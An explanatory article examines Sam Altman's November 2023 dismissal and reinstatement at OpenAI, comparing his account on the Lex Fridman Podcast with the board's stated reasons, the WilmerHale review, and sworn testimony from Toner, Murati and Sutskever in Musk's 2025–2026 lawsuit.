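# Sam Altman's account of his firing and return on the Lex Fridman Podcast (#419, March 2024)

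## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and what was known when Altman gave the interview?

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Tuesday night, it had agreed to take him back. Altman had helped found OpenAI in 2015 and had become the public face of the AI boom, so the affair made headlines around the world, but the company said little about its cause for more than three months. Altman gave his first long public account in March 2024, in an interview of almost two hours on Lex Fridman's podcast.

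The board had six members at the time. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three came from outside: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to fire Altman. OpenAI now calls the directors of that period its "prior board".

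### Why four people could dismiss him

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out. OpenAI began as a charity, and nobody outside its board had that power. Under the founding papers, which OpenAI filed in California with its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), the corporation has no capital stock, its only members are the directors, and only members can elect or remove a director. The board can remove any officer "with or without cause". These bylaws took effect in January 2016. OpenAI must have changed some of them since, because they allow at most seven directors and there were eight by March 2019, but the board still had wide freedom to dismiss a chief executive in 2023.

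In 2019 OpenAI needed billions of dollars for computing power, more than it could expect to raise in donations, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary that could take in investors. It capped their returns, at 100 times their investment for the first round, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) announced that the nonprofit's board controlled the new company. Every investor and employee had to sign an agreement that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its statement of principles, came before their own financial interest. OpenAI's mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity.

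Microsoft put $13 billion into OpenAI but got no seat on the board. *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) explained that neither Microsoft nor the venture capital firms could vote the directors out, as investors in a more conventional company might have done. They had other leverage, since Microsoft supplied the computing power that OpenAI's products ran on and investors could threaten to withhold future money. State attorneys general and the US tax authorities can also hold a nonprofit's directors accountable, but Darryll Jones, a law professor interviewed in Lincoln Daily News' *Few ways to force OpenAI governance changes*, said a large body of scholarship finds such enforcement badly lacking.

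Altman describes the structure in much the same way. At 7:03 in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, he says that the directors of a nonprofit "don't really answer to anyone but themselves" unless somebody writes other rules. A minute later he adds that the board had shrunk from nine people to six over about a year, and that its members then could not agree on whom to add. The board's size mattered because four votes are a majority on a board of six.

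When Altman gave the interview, no court had ruled on whether the directors had used their power properly. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) pointed out that directors of a Delaware nonprofit, like directors of a business, must inform themselves before deciding (the duty of care) and put the corporation's interests before their own (the duty of loyalty). The firm saw no sign that any director stood to gain personally from the dismissal. It was less sure whose interests the directors should have weighed. OpenAI's Charter says its "primary fiduciary duty" is to humanity, but the firm doubted that the law lets a board serve humanity while disregarding the investors and employees of its subsidiary.

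OpenAI has since reorganized. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and since October 2025 it has controlled a public benefit corporation in which investors hold ordinary, uncapped shares.

### From the dismissal to the return

The dates below follow Axios' *OpenAI chaos* (2023) and, for the hours of the first weekend, CNN (2023).

- Thursday 16 November: One of OpenAI's co-founders texted Altman in the evening and asked him to join a video call the next day. The same day, reportedly, the company approached Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, about taking over as chief executive.
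- Friday 17 November: At about noon in San Francisco Altman joined the call, which Sutskever had convened, and learned that he was out. The public announcement followed roughly half an hour later, with Murati as interim chief executive. Microsoft heard about a minute before everyone else. The board took away Brockman's seat and chairmanship but meant him to stay on as an employee; he resigned that evening.
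- Saturday 18 November: Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, wrote to staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. By then reporters were hearing that the board might want Altman back.
- Sunday 19 November: Altman returned to the office on a guest badge to negotiate. The talks broke down. Late that night the board replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming service Twitch, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.
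- Monday 20 November: Hundreds of employees signed an open letter telling the board to resign and reinstate the two men. If it refused, they said, they would leave for Microsoft. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed too and said publicly that he regretted his part in it.
- Tuesday 21 November: Shortly after 10 p.m. OpenAI announced a "deal in principle" for Altman's return under a new board.
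- Wednesday 29 November: The company formally reinstated Altman as chief executive and Brockman as president, and gave Microsoft a seat on the board as an observer without a vote.

Some accounts date the return to 22 November because the news broke after midnight on the East Coast; *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (Gordon, 2023) was filed at 1:51 a.m. Eastern time. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only director to stay on. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Altman and Brockman got their jobs back but not, for the time being, their board seats.

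Sources disagree about what share of the staff signed the letter, mostly because they give different figures for the size of the staff. Confino reported more than 700 signatures from roughly 750 employees, while Deliso (2024), in *Sam Altman to remain as CEO of OpenAI, rejoin board*, reported that nearly all of 800 employees signed. Either way, it was an overwhelming majority, and it changed the board's position completely because OpenAI would be worth little without its researchers. The letter is weaker as evidence about whether the dismissal was justified, because employees had reasons to want Altman back whether or not the board's complaint was fair. Foley & Lardner noted that employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and that the firing had put the sale in doubt.

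### The board's reason and the WilmerHale review

In its announcement of 17 November, OpenAI (2023) devoted one sentence to the complaint, saying that a "deliberative review process" had led the board to conclude that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this had hindered the board in doing its job. The directors gave no example and added only that they had lost confidence in him.

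CNN carried an account from the journalist Kara Swisher, whose sources described a clash between Altman, who wanted to develop AI aggressively, and directors who wanted more caution. Shear contradicted this almost immediately in a post that Fortune (2023) reproduced. He wrote that the board had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that its reasoning had been completely different, but he did not say what it was. The directors' detailed reasons became public only later, some of them under oath.

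Meanwhile, the new board ordered an inquiry. OpenAI reported in December that a committee of Taylor and Summers had chosen the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people, including members of the prior board and OpenAI executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. On 8 March 2024 OpenAI announced that the review was complete and published a summary of a few paragraphs, but did not release the full report.

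WilmerHale traced the dismissal to "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between the prior board and Altman. It found that the directors had not fired him out of worry about whether OpenAI's products were safe and secure, how fast the company was developing its technology, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners. It criticized the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without notifying key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. It found that they had expected the firing to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company. It concluded that they had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

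That last phrase means that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal, so the directors were free to keep him. It doesn't mean they were wrong to fire him, and the same sentence of the summary accepts that they had the discretion to do it. Some reporters read too much into the phrase. Gerut (2024), in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, took it as a finding that the board should not have fired him, and Deliso wrote that his removal "wasn't warranted".

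The summary also includes a finding more favorable to the prior board than the headlines suggested. WilmerHale concluded that the public statement of 17 November "accurately recounted" the board's decision and its reasons, which means that lack of candor was the directors' real reason and not a cover for something else. Taylor told reporters that the review had found the board "acted in good faith", according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation*. But the summary gives no example of a misleading statement and no finding on whether Altman misled anyone, so readers can't tell from it whether the directors were right about his candor. The directors' claim of a "deliberative review process" is also hard to reconcile with WilmerHale's view that they had made no full inquiry.

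The findings also call for caution because Taylor and Summers had joined the board in the same deal that brought Altman back, and they were now judging, among other things, whether that deal had been a good idea. This doesn't make the findings wrong, and WilmerHale had wide access to witnesses and documents. But without the full report, outsiders couldn't check the committee's summary of it.

On the day of the announcement, Altman told reporters that he was "pleased this whole thing is over" and complained of "people with an agenda" who leaked information to harm the company. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald also reported him saying that he could have handled a dispute with a former board member "with more grace and care".

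### The interview

The new board expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman and gave Altman back his board seat. It also elected three new members: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, the head of the grocery delivery company Instacart. Shortly before the interview, Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI with Altman and left its board in 2018, sued the company.

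Two of Altman's remarks suggest that the interview was recorded in mid-March. At 7:53 he says of the new board, "We've added some. We'll add more", so the conversation took place after the announcement of 8 March. At 30:37 he mentions that Musk has promised to open-source Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, "this week", which suggests the middle of the month. Fridman published the interview before the end of March.

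The interview covers the firing first, from 1:05 to 24:39, including a section on Sutskever that starts at 18:36. About ten minutes on Musk and his lawsuit follow. Most of the rest covers OpenAI's products, the supply of computing power and the prospect of AGI. Altman seriously discusses the November crisis twice more. At 58:31, after Fridman has teased him about blocking it out, he describes how hard he found it to keep working in the weeks after his return. At 1:38:14, asked whether he trusts himself with the power AGI would bring, he brings up, unprompted, the board's failed attempt to fire him.

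The interview is friendly. Fridman calls Musk "our mutual friend", and he asks more about what the weekend felt like than about what led up to it. In the 24 minutes on the firing, he never raises the board's charge about candor, and neither man mentions the WilmerHale review, which OpenAI had announced days before. Fridman comes closest at 6:01, when he asks how "deep and rigorous" the board's deliberations had been.

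## Why was Altman fired, by his account and by the board's?

### What Altman told Fridman

On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Altman described the firing as a mistake that decent people made in a badly designed institution. When Fridman asked how carefully the board had deliberated, Altman said the directors were "well-meaning people on the whole" and that people who feel time pressure make "suboptimal decisions" (6:22). The rest of his explanation was about the board as a whole, including its lack of accountability, its deadlock over new members, and the fact that few of the directors had much experience of sitting on boards (8:05). He later called the whole affair "a perfect storm of weirdness" (22:04).

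All this might explain how a board comes to make a bad decision, and Altman did think this was "a really bad decision" (1:38:14). But it doesn't explain why the directors wanted to dismiss him.

At 12:53 Altman says that on the Friday he was fired he "really couldn't get much in the way of answers". He gave the same account under oath two years later, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, but added something he hadn't mentioned to Fridman. He testified that the board would tell him only that he had not been consistently candid, and refused to go into why (Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*, live coverage in The Verge).

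Altman comes closest to addressing the board's charge at 24:06, where he grants that people could comment on "the level of trust I should have had" in the directors and on what he should have done differently. He gives no example, and he is talking about whether he trusted the board too much, while the directors' complaint was that they could not trust him.

### The directors' case

Helen Toner gave the board's side about two months later on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that for years Altman had made the board's job very difficult by withholding information, misrepresenting events at the company and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). She said he had an innocuous-sounding explanation for each incident, but all four directors who fired him eventually concluded that they could not believe what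 he told them. She rejected the theory that some technical advance had frightened the board. Altman responded the next day that he very significantly disagreed with her recollection.

Toner's argument is cumulative. No single incident has to justify the dismissal, and an innocent explanation of one doesn't explain the others. The weakness of such an argument is that people who already distrust a colleague tend to read every ambiguous event as further reason for distrust, so it matters a good deal how well each incident withstands scrutiny.

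Musk's lawsuit greatly improved the evidence on why the board fired Altman. Toner, McCauley and Murati all gave sworn pretrial depositions. Heath (2026) reported in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that they testified in 2025 and that parts of the depositions became public in January 2026. Jurors in Oakland watched the recordings on 6 and 7 May 2026. Musk claimed that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the jury did not have to decide whether the directors had been right to fire Altman. The witnesses also had interests of their own. Toner and McCauley had lost their board seats in the fight with Altman, and Murati now ran a rival AI company.

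Toner's sworn account matched what she had said in 2024. She testified that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior", with "no one single cause" (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). The pattern concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley said the directors had "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff, the Piedmont Exedra reported. She also said they had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, and that others at the company were copying his dishonesty.

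### ChatGPT's launch

Toner said in the 2024 interview that the board had no advance notice of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and learned of it on Twitter. Under oath, she said she had found out from screenshots there (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things", and she concluded that Altman didn't much want to help the board oversee him.

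Shivon Zilis, who was a director at the time of the launch and left the board in 2023, supported her. Zilis testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about the lack of communication, and that this was the first worry about Altman she had raised internally. She is not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). "Entire board" can't be literally right, because Altman and two of his OpenAI colleagues sat on it. The complaint makes sense only as one from the outside directors.

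Altman didn't deny this when he replied to Toner in May 2024. He suggested that the release hadn't seemed important enough beforehand to need reporting. His explanation has some merit, because developers had been able to use the underlying model, GPT-3.5, since March 2022, and OpenAI thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research preview. Almost nobody foresaw how popular it would become.

Whether Altman did anything wrong depends on what the directors had asked him to tell them, and no rule or agreement requiring him to report such releases has become public. Without one, the board can fairly complain that he kept it poorly informed, but that is well short of deceit. Toner's remark that she was used to it also reflects on the directors, who had a year between the launch and the firing to insist on better reporting.

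### The Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund was a $175 million venture fund that carried OpenAI's name but legally belonged to Altman. Toner complained that he never told the board he owned it, while constantly presenting himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. Directors were surprised to learn he owned it, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. They saw that the arrangement kept the fund's profits from OpenAI's investors.

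Altman's lack of candor about the fund seems to have weighed heavily. Field and Lopatto (2026), also writing for The Verge, put it first among the reasons in their notes on the testimony about the firing. That is slightly at odds with Toner's statement that there was no single cause, though one incident in a pattern can be worse than the rest.

OpenAI said in February 2024 that it had put the fund in Altman's name because this was the quickest way to get started, and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. He gave up ownership that spring. Lopatto and Field reported that at the trial, Altman said he had temporarily been the general partner, the party that runs such a fund, because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and anyone else in that role would have faced "adverse tax consequences". He said he never received any money from the fund.

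These explanations are compatible, and they are some evidence that he wasn't enriching himself. But they don't address Toner's charge that he hadn't told the board. If the arrangement was an innocent convenience, he could have explained it to five other directors in a few minutes.

Toner's description of what Altman claimed about his finances is harder to confirm. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, which is a narrower claim than having no financial interest. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, attacked even the narrower claim at the trial because it left out an indirect stake. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported that Altman confirmed he holds such a stake through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run. His Senate answer was accurate about shares in his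 own name but omitted this indirect stake. He may have made the broader claim to the directors in private, but no record of that is public.

Zilis raised a related worry about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which both Altman and Brockman had invested. Altman testified that he had fully disclosed his conflicts of interest and had withdrawn from decisions where appropriate. But he tells Fridman at 1:11:53 that Helion is "doing the best work" on nuclear fusion without mentioning his investment.

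### What Altman said about safety checks

Toner also said in 2024 that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so the directors could not tell how well those processes worked. She gave no details, and this was the hardest of her charges to assess at the time. Three incidents have since become public.

- **The GPT-4 enhancements.** In the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. This comes from the summary of Hagey's book.
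- **The test in India.** Microsoft tried out GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the board. The same summary describes the incident, and TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* called it one of the red flags that led to the firing.
- **The legal clearance.** Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, the internal body that reviewed models before release. That was false, she said, according to Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*.

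McCauley identified the model in the third incident as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4. A report reposted by Sarkari Forms says she also placed its launch in India. This probably confuses two events, since the other accounts connect India with Microsoft's earlier test of GPT-4 itself.

The incidents support Toner's charge to different degrees. The first fits it exactly, because Altman made a specific but incorrect statement to the board about a safety check. But the public evidence for it is a journalist's reconstruction from insiders' accounts. Murati's evidence is sworn and concerns a conversation she took part in, but Altman was speaking to her, not the directors. The lawyer also asked Murati only whether Altman was telling the truth as she understood it. She could be mistaken about what the legal department had decided, or Altman could have misunderstood the lawyers. The Indian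 test involved an omission, and its seriousness depends on what Altman knew and when.

Toner's testimony also helps explain why directors would care so much about a procedural matter. She compared building AI models to alchemy and said there was no clear-cut way to test whether one was safe. The deployment safety board's methods had become only "somewhat less slapdash" over time. Outside directors could hardly evaluate a model themselves, but they could ask whether the review had taken place, and they had to rely on executives for the answer.

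Even if safety reviews were among the things Altman misreported, WilmerHale could still be right that concerns about product safety did not cause the dismissal. A director can think a particular model harmless and still refuse to keep a chief executive who gives a false account of how the company checked it. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made this point in court as an expert witness on nonprofits, for which Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that none was required. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, the Piedmont Exedra reported. He was judging a hypothetical, but his reasoning is sound and applies outside AI too.

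So Toner and WilmerHale can both be right, and their accounts are consistent with Emmett Shear's early statement that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement on safety. But safety was still relevant to the firing, because several of the statements the directors had stopped believing were about safety. Someone who knew only OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review might not realize this. McCauley testified that she expected the stakes for AI safety to get "a lot higher", which made reliable information from Altman more important to her.

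### The dispute over Toner's paper

In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that described the safety approach of Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI leaders, more favorably than OpenAI's. Toner says that the paper enraged Altman and that he then "started lying to other board members" to push her off the board.

Testimony at the trial was more specific. Field and Lopatto reported that Altman had told Sutskever that another director thought Toner should resign, and that this director denied ever saying so. Newspapers citing unnamed people had earlier identified her as McCauley. If the testimony is accurate, the incident is among the most damaging to Altman, because he would have invented a colleague's opinion to get rid of a critic. Poor reporting habits are a less plausible explanation for this than for his silence about ChatGPT. He might have read too much into something McCauley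 said, but then one would expect him to point to the remark.

The paper probably did not cause the firing, though some early coverage gave that impression. Toner thinks the press made far too much of it. She says the dispute came in late October, when the directors were already seriously discussing whether to dismiss Altman, and that it confirmed their existing distrust of him. A chief executive would naturally be annoyed when one of his own directors praised a competitor in print, and Altman was free to argue openly that she should leave the board.

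Altman has admitted some fault here, though not the fault she alleges. On 8 March 2024 he told reporters he could have handled a dispute better, almost certainly this one. He made no similar admission to Fridman a few days later.

### Altman's answers under oath

Altman testified in person on 12 May 2026. Molo began his cross-examination by asking whether Altman was completely trustworthy, then went through the former colleagues who had called him dishonest. Altman said he disagreed with them and believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". He would not concede that the old board had removed him for lying. He said there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he was "not trying to deceive the board" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

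This differs from what he told Fridman in 2024, when he attributed the firing to the board's structure, its inexperience and the pressure of the moment. By 2026 he was describing a failure of communication between himself and the directors, in wording closer to WilmerHale's, and he said he felt bad about the misunderstandings. He had also become less generous about the directors' motives. In the interview he had called them "well-meaning people", but now he said that what they did felt like "an incredible betrayal", according to California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*. The change may reflect the setting more than his opinions, since he had good reason to avoid the subject of candor on a friendly podcast but could not avoid it in court.

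Altman denies intending to deceive the directors, but he could have given them a false picture without meaning to, and for some of the charges that is plausible. A busy executive could fail to mention a product launch he thought minor or a fund structure he regarded as paperwork. Misunderstanding is a weaker explanation where people say he told them something specific and untrue, as with the three enhancements, the legal clearance and the opinion he attributed to another director. Any one of these could be an honest error, but three are harder to explain that way. However, the accounts come largely from people who had fallen out with him, and few public documents would settle what he said.

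The board's original charge didn't require intent either, since a chief executive can fail to be "consistently candid" by leaving his directors to find things out for themselves. Altman has more or less accepted that this happened with ChatGPT, at least.

Murati agreed with the directors about much of Altman's conduct, but she wanted him to remain chief executive in November 2023. She testified that he would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", and that he had at times deceived her, the Khaleej Times reported. She said similar problems continued after he returned. Yet she pressed the directors for a fuller justification than they were willing to give, and she thought they had not followed a process that anyone could trust.

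Toner's testimony supports her account of the process. Toner acknowledged that before it acted, the board had not let Altman or Brockman give their side, looked at their personnel files, or consulted Microsoft or any other investor. She had complained that Altman could always explain an incident away. The directors may have seen little point in hearing him do it again, but they therefore dismissed him without putting their evidence to him.

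## What part did Ilya Sutskever play, and how did Altman get back?

Sutskever pressed the other directors to dismiss Altman, voted for it and gave him the news himself. Altman mentions none of this on the Lex Fridman Podcast. When Fridman asks how the two men get on now, Altman answers "I love Ilya" and says he hopes they will work together for the rest of his career (18:57). He won't discuss Sutskever's plans or explain his public silence since November, but he tells a story about Sutskever playing with a puppy at a recent dinner party (21:43).

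Fridman also brings up a popular theory that Sutskever had turned on Altman after seeing something frightening in OpenAI's research. "Ilya has not seen AGI", Altman replies, and neither has anyone else at the company (19:28). He then praises how seriously Sutskever takes the dangers of AI. Altman was right to reject the theory, because when Sutskever later testified, he complained about Altman's conduct and not about any breakthrough. Altman also had a decent reason for tact in March 2024, since Sutskever still worked at OpenAI and his future there was unsettled. But neither man says in the exchange that Sutskever had voted to fire Altman.

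### The 52-page memo

In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* of 1 October 2025, Sutskever says under oath that he had been discussing Altman's conduct with the three outside directors, and that one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He put together a 52-page memo. On its first page he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of pitting them against one another. When Musk's lawyer Molo asked what action he had thought appropriate, Sutskever said "Termination". He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

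Sutskever sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He didn't send it to Altman because he believed that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". This fear helps explain why the directors never put their evidence to Altman.

Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He rejected the word "planning" because removal wasn't feasible for most of that time. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which he got after a series of departures. Altman describes the same departures to Fridman as a weakness in OpenAI's governance. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported from the trial that Sutskever had collected evidence for about a year, but his deposition suggests that he thought about removal for that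 long and collected the screenshots only when the directors asked.

Toner testified that Sutskever's approach to her was a starting point for the decision to fire Altman, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). At one stage she proposed the milder step of setting Altman more specific goals and reviewing his performance after 12 months, but Sutskever objected that Altman would meet the goals and the management problems would remain. This account comes from the journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as summarized in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). Sutskever did not always side with Toner. He thought her paper praising Anthropic was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director, and at one point he supported removing her from the board.

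The memo's weakness was its sourcing. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, took him through the memo section by section:

| Allegation in the memo | How Sutskever knew | Whom he hadn't asked |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behavior | Murati, repeating what Brad Lightcap had told her | Lightcap |
| Altman lied to Murati about whether GPT-4 Turbo needed a safety review | Murati's screenshots | Jason Kwon, whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported |
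| Altman set Murati and Daniela Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, against each other | Murati | Amodei |
| Altman subtly retaliated after Murati criticized him | Murati's screenshots | Diane Yoon, who had attended their meetings |
| Altman told Sutskever and Jakub Pachocki, a research leader, conflicting things about how the company would be run | His own dealings with Altman | |

Asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said it "didn't occur" to him. He had fully believed Murati. He had suggested in the memo that the directors talk to certain employees, but he didn't know whether they did. He also didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review. He told Eddy that no new facts had changed his view, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in matters like this.

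At the trial, Molo listed both Sutskever and Murati among the former colleagues who had accused Altman of dishonesty, The Mendocino Voice reported. But on the safety review, Sutskever was repeating what Murati had told him, so the two shouldn't always count as separate witnesses.

Sutskever did have some evidence of his own. Besides making the conflicting statements to him and Pachocki, Altman had told him directly that another director wanted Toner gone, which is disputed. By Hao's account, this was one claim that Sutskever did check. The director denied it, saying she hadn't read Toner's paper at the time and had only advised Altman to speak to Toner directly. Altman could conceivably have taken that advice as agreement, but that would have been a very loose interpretation.

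### Why Sutskever changed sides

On Monday 20 November 2023, Sutskever publicly expressed regret and threatened to quit unless the board resigned, according to *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman* (Hetzner and Ivanova, 2023). Microsoft had offered to hire all of OpenAI's staff, and most of them were threatening to go. In court on 11 May 2026, Sutskever said he had believed that the company "would be destroyed" unless he switched sides, according to *Sutskever’s concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman* (Hemmadi, 2026). The Observer reported that he called backing Altman's return a "Hail Mary", a desperate last attempt.

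He had badly misjudged his colleagues. He testified in his deposition that he hadn't expected employees to feel strongly about the firing either way.

Sutskever recalled a meeting after the firing at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. At least one other director, Toner, disagreed, answering that it could be consistent. Her point has some logic, since the board's duty was to make sure AGI benefits humanity, which isn't the same as keeping one company alive. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

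Sutskever's regret was therefore about the consequences of the firing. He hadn't decided that Altman was honest, and in 2026 he repeated under oath that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. But he said that his fellow directors had rushed, lacked experience and accepted "legal advice that wasn't very good", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* (2026). Much of this matches what Altman told Fridman about inexperienced people making a poor decision under pressure. Sutskever and Altman disagree about whether the board had a good reason to act.

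Sutskever held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, Reuters reported, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. He now runs a competing laboratory, Safe Superintelligence, but the stake and the fees gave him reasons not to damage OpenAI. His testimony against its chief executive is therefore somewhat more credible than an ordinary rival's. The stake may also have given him a financial motive for rescuing OpenAI in 2023, though he testified that he wasn't worried about his shares that weekend.

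About two months after Altman said he hoped for a lifelong collaboration, Sutskever announced that he was leaving. In his post of 14 May 2024, which Fortune (2024) reproduced, he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman, Brockman and Murati. People rarely criticize their employer in a farewell message, and this one is hard to reconcile with the memo. In his deposition he said he had left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better. By the time of the deposition, he hadn't spoken to Altman for perhaps ten months or a year. A lawyer for OpenAI told the court that Sutskever had been estranged from Altman and Brockman since the firing, despite attempts to repair the relationships. Altman's story about the dinner party suggests that he and Sutskever were still meeting socially in early 2024.

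### Friday and Saturday: the first offer to return

Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel, about to watch a Formula 1 race, when he joined the video call and Sutskever told him he was fired. According to Hao, Altman asked how he could help. He tells Fridman that after some "confusion and rage" he accepted the decision "very quickly" (14:22). By Friday evening he was talking to people about starting a small, focused AGI research effort, and it hadn't occurred to him that anyone might reverse the firing. Then OpenAI's executives told him they planned to fight it.

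Brockman gave his version in 2026 on the podcast *The Knowledge Project*. According to the show notes, Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, he quit on the day of the firing and helped design a backup company called "Phoenix" at Altman's house the next morning. This supports Altman's claim that he was already looking ahead, but it also shows that the plan was more concrete than the "very focused AGI research effort" he described to Fridman. A rival company that OpenAI's staff could join would have given Altman more leverage in any negotiation, even if he didn't plan it for that purpose.

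Altman says two directors phoned him on Saturday morning to say they hadn't meant to destabilize the company and to ask whether he would talk about coming back (15:18). He doesn't name them, but D'Angelo was probably one, since he was the director dealing with Altman by Sunday. Altman says he didn't want to return at first, and he said the same under oath. A text he sent to Murati on Sunday also supports his account that the board approached him. In it, he asked why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back".

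Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday the directors also discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, which Altman doesn't mention to Fridman. Sutskever didn't know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her. He joined a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, who were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended very quickly.

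Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He said that the other directors were "a lot more supportive" and that, as he recalled, Toner was the most supportive. He disliked the deal and was giving his impression of their views two years later, and he couldn't remember whether anyone had argued for it. At the trial he confirmed that the talks had taken place.

The merger talks suggest that the directors had no settled plan for running OpenAI without Altman. They seem to have been exploring his return and a takeover by a competitor on the same weekend. Eddy hinted at a conspiracy in her questions and had Sutskever confirm that Toner had once been associated with Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization linked to Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Daniela Amodei. But by Sutskever's account, the merger was proposed after the firing, and he had wanted Altman gone for a year but strongly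 opposed a merger.

### Sunday night

Altman recalls hearing every few hours that a deal was almost done. Then the board appointed Emmett Shear as interim chief executive, which Altman calls "the low point of the whole thing" (16:04).

Altman's texts with Murati, which became trial exhibits, fit this account well. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, counted 78 messages over 14 hours. Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree on a board "configuration", but that Altman and Satya Nadella had rejected it and wanted to prepare a "plan b". Later, while Murati was in a meeting he wasn't allowed to join, Altman asked her whether things looked "directionally good or bad". Her reply, "Directionally very bad", became a popular joke during the trial. She told him that the directors wanted a new chief executive that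 night, and described Shear as a "rando twitch guy". Field puts this exchange at about 2:30 on Monday morning, but that is probably universal time, which would make it early Sunday evening in San Francisco.

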